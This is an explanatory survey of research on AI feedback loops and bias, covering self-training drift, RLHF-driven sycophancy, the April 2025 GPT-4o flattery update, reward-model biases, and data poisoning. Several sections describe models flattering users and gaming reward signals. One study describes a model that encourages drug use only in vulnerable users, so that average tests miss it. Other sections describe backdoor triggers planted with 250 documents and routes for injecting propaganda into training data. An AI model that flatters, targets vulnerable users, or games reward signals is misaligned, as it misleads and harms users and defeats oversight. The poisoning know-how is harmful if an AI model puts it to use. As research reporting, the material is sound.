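Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, tested a harsher case, in which a model's own text replaced all the human text in its training data. They first trained language models on real US news articles from left- and right-leaning outlets. In each of three further rounds, the current model wrote continuations of 5,000 articles, and the researchers trained the next model on those continuations.

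They also reduced the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22%, as if left-leaning readers were giving up on a model that served them badly. To measure the bias, they had each model continue 1,000 other articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and used a classifier to count the right-leaning continuations. An unbiased model should score about 50%. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

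| Right-leaning continuations (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, each round building on the last model | 56 | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Real articles, each round building on the last model | 56 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| Own text, each round restarting from the original model | 56 | 62 | 65 | 65 |
| Real articles, each round restarting from the original model | 56 | 56 | 57 | 61 |

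When each round started from the previous round's model, training on the model's own text raised the right-leaning share from 56% to 71%, compared with 60% for real articles. Coherence also fell from 2.54 to 2.25 on a three-point scale. Restarting each round from the original model limited the drift, presumably because the bias could then pass to the next model only through the text.

The left's falling share probably explains little of this. The researchers set the decline in advance, and real articles with the same decline produced a much smaller shift. In a separate test with the older Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74% when the left's share fell and to 75% when the left's share stayed fixed. Training on the model's own text was apparently the main cause.

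The models generated their training text by sampling, which Taori and Hashimoto found to be the more stable method. But the training data included no new human writing, so their formula sets no limit on the drift. Keeping the original articles and all earlier text in the training data slowed the drift but did not reverse it.

The training method also mattered. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. They chose the better answer by writing quality alone. The right-leaning share did not rise, going from 63% to 61%, and writing quality improved.

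The groups compared were easy and hard maths problems, not groups of people. The performance gap between them shrank, but overall accuracy fell. This is a form of levelling down, as with the hair-product ads that both groups of people saw less often after Meta's correction.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to select the model's training text more carefully. For each article, the model writes at least four continuations, and a program scores each one:

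score = fluency + 3 × faithfulness

Fluency ranges from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is +1 if the text is similar enough to the article's real continuation and −1 if it is not. A faithful text scores at least 3 overall, even if it is clumsy, so it always ranks above an unfaithful one, which scores at most −2. The program also generates and keeps more text for the disadvantaged group.

This method reduced the political drift more than the four alternatives tested. In a second task, which measured a growing preference for factual over creative writing, it came second to keeping the old data. A practical drawback is that the method requires the real continuation of each article for comparison, and a developer with enough human text for that could also train on it directly.

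### People who absorb a system's bias

The people who use a system can also be part of the feedback loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

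The model amplified the bias in people's answers because those answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was only 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time.

Another group of people then did the task with the biased model. They answered first, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the model, but by the last block of trials they gave it as their first answer 61% of the time.

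People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such increase. Those answers were less biased than the model's, and people gave them less weight, changing their minds in 11% of disagreements with a person but 33% of disagreements with the AI. When participants saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, the figure in the last block was only 55%.

People can also learn good judgement from an AI system. In a different task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, although the two effects were equally large. People who underestimate a biased system's influence will probably do little to resist it.

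The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. After seeing these pictures, people picked a white man more often than before when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

These were short laboratory tasks, and nobody trained a second model on the judgements of people influenced by the first. The experiments therefore show that bias can pass from people to AI and from AI to people, but not whether it would keep growing if the loop were repeated.

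Biased recommendations can also influence hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people choosing job candidates without AI selected different groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from a racially biased model, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. This suggests that human review can be a weak safeguard. The doctors in the hospital programme also corrected little of their software's bias. If a company later trains a model on its recruiters' choices, the first model's bias will appear in the data as human judgement.

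### The lock-in hypothesis

Chatbots learn from their users' messages and ratings, and they also influence what those users believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps making measurements and tells the AI her current estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. Each user treats this result as independent evidence, although it already includes her estimate, so she counts that estimate twice. The AI then learns her more confident estimate and passes it on to everyone.

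The result depends on how much weight the AI gives each user (λ₁) and how much weight each user gives the AI (λ₂). One trip around the loop multiplies the existing confidence by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is at most 1, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the repeated opinions grow faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to exceed 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A larger group doesn't necessarily lock in, though, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users.

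Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people discussed topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how lock-in could happen, but language models may be more easily swayed than people, and no new evidence entered the discussion.

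Finally, the researchers looked for signs of lock-in among real users in about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models for a year. If users and models reinforce each other's beliefs, the range of ideas in users' messages should narrow faster after each update to a model trained on newer human data. On the main measure, covering ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in this range turned downwards at all three updates they could examine.

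The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six tests suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues also don't know why diversity fell, because a new version can differ in many ways and people may have changed what they used it for. A narrower range of topics is not the same as a false belief that resists evidence. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run because they control their own chatbots and can follow users for longer.

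## What does a chatbot learn from its users' ratings?

Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a close variant. They start with a pretrained model that has also learned from example conversations to answer questions rather than just continue the text. The model writes several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine, and people rank them from best to worst, as Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026).

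### From choices to a reward

The developer uses these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

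The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a limit, the chatbot would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty and trains the chatbot to maximise:

average score − β × drift

Drift (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far this training has moved the probabilities of the chatbot's answers. The number β sets how heavily the training penalizes drift.

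Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. If training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to:

old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose a model originally agreed with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers one point higher than answers that correct the user.

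| | Model agrees with the false belief (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20 |
| β = 1 | 40 |
| β = 0.5 | 65 |
| β = 0.25 | 93 |

So if 73% of raters prefer agreement, the model can end up agreeing 93% of the time. A higher β reduces this effect, but it also limits the improvements the developer wants, because the penalty applies to every change. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 0.5 would raise that to about 7%, so training does less harm on questions the model already reliably answered correctly.

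Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an unfounded objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This made the chatbot more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model fully trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than before that training.

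A few errors that nearly every rater spots can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, so counting how often raters prefer agreement isn't enough to predict the effect. This is because a lopsided preference implies a much larger gap in scores than a mild one. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60% to 40% in each of nine comparisons, and the correcting answer by 99% to 1% in one more. Each of the nine implies a lead of about 0.4 points for the agreeing answer, but the last implies a lead of about 4.6 for the correcting answer, so correcting answers score slightly higher on average.

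Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, ratings should favour sycophancy most when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons. Shapira and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points from any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, subtracting one point would keep agreement at 20% for any β. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, though, because an answer can support a false belief just by leaving something out.

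### Who gives ratings, and what they leave out

Paid raters usually follow the developer's guidelines, and outsiders know little about who most of them are, as Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects*. One exception is the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India gave their own opinions instead of following a rubric. Even there, half of the people rated 26 conversations or fewer, while some rated many more and so had far more influence.

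Ratings from users are free and come from the people the chatbot is supposed to serve, but few users give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. Hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say a friendly goodbye. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, notes that users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may mostly be rating especially good or bad answers. Users who quietly give up on a chatbot leave no rating. Ratings can therefore be unrepresentative even if nobody abuses them.

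A rating also doesn't record the user's reason for giving it. Suppose an answer is correct, well organised, friendly and in line with the user's politics. The user might give it a thumbs-up for any of these reasons, and the reward model will give weight to whichever features best predict ratings overall. A thumbs-up contains even less information than a choice between two answers, because there is no second answer to compare it with.

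### The case for user feedback

Developers have good reasons to use these ratings anyway. Paid raters judge answers by the company's standards, which may not match what users need, and often only the user knows whether an answer solved the problem.

Han and colleagues, who worked at Meta, found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and compared its scores for ten versions of the chatbot with the results of live tests. The correlation was 0.95, so a developer could use such a model to spot an unpopular update before releasing it.

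The researchers then used the predicted hearts as a reward to train three versions of a chatbot. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three versions, but the weight for hearts differed.

| Weight of hearts | Change in hearts from users (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7 |
| 0.3 | +28 |

Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts, and the chatbot's tone became bubblier. When training weighted hearts too heavily, the chatbot started ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without improving the answers. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that developers should combine hearts with separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because hearts alone mainly measure a positive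 tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI got this balance wrong in a GPT-4o update released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

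An added reward can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal but two points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and ratings a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If ratings have a weight of 0.6 instead, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

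The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. The company later admitted this was a mistake. The user test was also poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the model had just learned to maximise.

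Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned the company. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. The version had done best in user tests because people came back more often.

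OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. With GPT-5, it cut the share of sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*.

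OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. The company considers the ratings a likely contributor but still calls user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Bias that comes with better answers

Ratings can also strengthen a bias that raters don't like. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by deliberately linking bias to quality in Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They trained it to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, or poor answers that did not. They used the word as a stand-in for a bias because it was easy to count.

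GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. When people rated answers the same way, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. Training on GPT-4.1's choices raised the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%.

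When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its choices favored the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time, because the word had almost always appeared in the better answer during training.

The effect was smaller when answers with the word were only slightly better. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raised the share with the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the word were equally good, the share did not rise. The selection method also amplified all nine other biases the researchers built in, including sexism, populism and promotion of Coca-Cola.

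Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models that penalised the word still scored the answers containing it higher, because those answers were better. The researchers also tried three methods designed to make reward models more robust. Two of them limited the share of answers containing the word to 59% and 67%, but the resulting models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With the third method, the share reached 100% and the resulting model beat the original in more than 90% of comparisons.

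Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. Something similar happened by accident at OpenAI, though with a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

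OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful, nerdy writing. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, probably partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training examples. The reward came from OpenAI, not from users' ratings, but the case shows that an irrelevant feature can spread along with a style that a developer rewards. People noticed the goblins because they were odd, and a slight political slant could be much harder to spot.

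### What reward models overvalue

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested how reward models respond to length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The preferences of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

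People had a slight tendency to prefer responses with less of the five features, while a reward model had a moderate tendency to give higher ratings to responses with more of them. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may often accompany real expertise. A reward model can then learn to reward the jargon itself, just as Hahm's learned to reward the word "AI".

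The four reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, roughly 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose them about 75–85% of the time. These three chatbots are no longer current, but the result is a reason to check an AI judge for sycophancy before using it to replace human raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on extra examples that marked answers with too much jargon, padding or another of these features as the worse choice. This reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did and now chose them even less often. It is debatable whether that is a failure, since people's own liking for flattery is part of the problem.

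Reward models can also work less well for some groups of users. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to convert the texts into African American English. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate at picking the better answer, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the same request was in African American English, it gave the higher score to an answer that stated the PIN as "1234".

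All 17 reward models also scored the standard English version of an answer higher than the version converted to African American English. This is less conclusive, because converting text by rules can make it sound unnatural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly preferred standard English and nine preferred African American English. That test isn't decisive either, because the texts had no prompts, which reward models normally need.

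The reward models favoured replies in standard English even when the prompt was in African American English. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to reply that way too, which some speakers of the dialect might want and others might not. The rewards also seem unlikely to remove the hidden prejudice against the dialect that Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-4.

### When each side trains its own chatbot

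People's politics influence which chatbot they choose. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

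Törnberg and colleagues then tested what could happen if each chatbot learned only from its own audience. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, based on how Democrats and Republicans had answered 500 survey questions. Simulated Democrats gave 90% of the feedback to one copy, and simulated Republicans gave 90% to the other. Each simulated user preferred the available answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular one. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly.

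| Model | Questions the two copies answered differently (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 |

These are averages over five training runs. Some of the differences may be random, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same mix of users. But in every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. The effect could also spread beyond the subjects covered in training. When the researchers left an area such as foreign policy out of Qwen's training, its copies still differed on more than a third of the questions in that area, on average.

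The experiment was a deliberate stress test. Real audiences are probably less divided than 90% to 10%, since Democrats and Republicans differed by about 10 to 20 percentage points in their choice of chatbot. Gentler training also reduced the difference between the two copies, which then differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

Pooling feedback, so that each copy also learns from the general population, reduced the divergence in a smaller test.

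| Share of feedback from the general population (%) | Questions the two copies answered differently (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 |
| 25 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 16.9 |
| 75 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

This test used one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a single training run per row, so the exact figures are uncertain. The steady decline is still good evidence that the source of the feedback made the two copies diverge.

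To study the longer run, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots. Each chatbot has a political position between −1 (left) and +1 (right), which changes in every round by:

η × (average position of its users − its own position) − λ × its own position

Here η is how strongly the chatbot responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back towards neutral. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. A chatbot whose users stayed at an average of +0.32 would settle at about +0.27. Raising λ to 0.05 would lower that value to +0.16.

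In the simulation, though, users also switch to chatbots closer to their own views. A chatbot that starts slightly to the right attracts more conservatives, whose feedback moves it further right. Whether small differences grow depends on how much users care about a chatbot's politics, how strongly it responds to feedback and how firmly the developer keeps it from shifting. The gap grows under some realistic estimates of these factors but not others. Researchers have not yet shown that real users would switch because of differences created by feedback.

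Pooling ratings doesn't make a chatbot neutral, because someone still has to decide whose ratings to include and how much weight to give minority views. Pooling is also hard to arrange across companies, because they compete and treat their users' feedback as private property.

### One chatbot that agrees with everyone

A single chatbot could learn to tell each user what that user's side prefers, rather than splitting into a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with each user's party labelled. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for 3–4%. This was the reverse of the earlier experiment, in which Qwen's two copies had diverged most and Mistral's least. The contrast could be a coincidence, since there was only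 one run per model.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the opinions it inferred from users' wording, even extreme ones.

In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who rewarded this. It did so even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, and still behaved appropriately with the rest. It could identify the 2% because their background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change, partly because a model that misbehaves with so few people looks normal on average.

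Some real chatbots already adjust their political answers to the user. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, using scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking about a particular issue. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

| System | Answers about abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT | Took a position that matched each user's views |
| Grok | Agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |
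| Claude | Answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without adopting their views, and almost never answered anyone else |
| Gemma | Declined to take a position with any user |

Five of the six systems held the same position on climate change and Nazism with every user. All six agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which suggests that the systems that held back on politics could adapt to users but had been steered away from doing so on political topics. The study can't show whether user ratings caused the mirroring, because a system's instructions, filters and other training also affect its answers.

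Memory can also make a chatbot more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to compare models' responses with and without this history. Giving a model a stored profile of the user had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after reading made-up conversations that contained nothing about the user, so personal information wasn't the only cause.

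Models mirrored people's political views only when they could infer those views accurately. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that participants said the models had understood their politics correctly about half the time.

A chatbot that adapts its answers to each user's politics might give people less reason to choose a partisan one. But two people could then ask it the same question, get opposite answers and never find out. A tester who reveals nothing about their own politics could also miss the difference.

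## Can a few people corrupt the data or the ratings on purpose?

In experiments, a few people can corrupt the data or the ratings, at least with small models. Anyone can publish text that developers may collect for training, and users can rate a chatbot's answers, though outsiders can't rewrite its instructions the way xAI's staff did with Grok. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers trained and attacked themselves, so it is unclear how often such attacks happen in practice.

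### Records that make a model discriminate

Early work on data poisoning mostly aimed to make models less accurate. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo aimed to make a model discriminate without losing much accuracy, so that the tampering would be harder to notice. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) also targets fairness, as well as accuracy.

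Accuracy can hide the damage. In an invented example, a model judges 500 applicants from each of two groups, half of them qualified, and makes 50 mistakes in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected, before tampering | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| Wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected, after tampering | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 |
| Accepted before tampering | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) |
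| Accepted after tampering | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |

The model is still right 90% of the time, but group B's acceptance rate has fallen to two thirds of group A's.

Solans and colleagues added specially designed records to data on 6,167 offenders in Florida. A model trained on this data predicted who would be rearrested within two years. The added records widened the gaps between groups but reduced accuracy only modestly. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy affected fairness much less.

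The attacker didn't need to see the model or its original training data, because records designed to mislead a similar model often worked on the real one too. Without that access, though, the attack became erratic once the planted records exceeded about 20%, and the drop in accuracy would have been easy to notice. The attack also worked less well on decision trees and random forests, two common types of model. Few outsiders could plant so many records in a court's files, but an open online survey would be an easier target.

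### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad documents can corrupt a chatbot that learns from a vast amount of text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to write gibberish whenever they saw a particular phrase.

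One hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. Success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained two existing chatbots to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

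These results don't show that 250 documents could make a chatbot prejudiced. A secret phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing in the clean text counteracts what the model learns about it from the planted documents. A planted prejudice against women would have to compete with everything else the model learns about women.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this effect. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

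### Planting a preference or a prejudice

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closer to testing bias. They planted short texts that contained no secret phrase and praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. These are the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

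| Planted share of the pretraining text (%) | Favours the promoted company after pretraining (%) | Favours it after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.001 | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.5 | 54.0 |

Even the smallest share, roughly 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), had a clear effect at first. That is not much more than the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. But ordinary post-training on clean examples removed most of the preference. With the largest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

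Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text could reach a training dataset through the comment sections of websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would still have to reach about 190,000 pages. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, whose defences might have stopped many of the comments. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser.

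Attackers could also target the post-training data, which is much smaller and sometimes comes from contractors or volunteers. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a health chatbot that learned to refuse questions from one racial group after an attack on 1% of this data, creating a gap in demographic parity of 23 percentage points. The gap was 27 points for a résumé-screening system that learned not to summarise applications from one university. Developers expect chatbots to refuse some requests, so they could easily mistake a biased refusal for caution.

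In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) planted examples that paired questions in African American English with stereotyped, toxic replies. They then asked two small Llama models questions in both that dialect and standard English, and used a classifier to score the toxicity of the answers.

| Planted examples / clean examples | 1B model, African American English | 1B model, standard English | 3B model, African American English | 3B model, standard English |
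|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 200 / about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 / 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 200 / 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The answers to African American English usually became more toxic, but the results were erratic. With 15,000 clean examples, the 3B model was far more toxic after 50 planted examples than after 200. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but a comparison of two models with such uneven results isn't enough to establish that.

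The poisoned models' answers could have low toxicity scores and still contain racial stereotypes. At the highest dose of planted examples, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found stereotypes in 72% of the 3B model's answers to prompts in the dialect. The poisoned models also used racial slurs on request, although the planted examples contained none. The models must have learned the slurs earlier, and the planted examples apparently weakened the training that had suppressed them. An attacker may therefore not need to teach a model a prejudice it already has.

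### Propaganda through training or search

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots from outside is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that the network was mainly trying to get its articles into AI training data, not to attract readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

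*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this figure because NewsGuard had not published all its questions, some were obscure, and its count mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025, the study's researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

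All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none in response to widely debunked claims. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. The study used only 13 questions, and companies have since replaced the chatbots it tested, but it is good evidence that ordinary users would rarely have encountered these sites.

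A data void can still involve manipulation, because a network can deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, notes that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. Lawfare describes both accidental exposure to propaganda and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. The remedy depends more on how the propaganda reaches the chatbot than on whether someone planned it. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has probably found the page through web search, and the developer can block the site without retraining the model.

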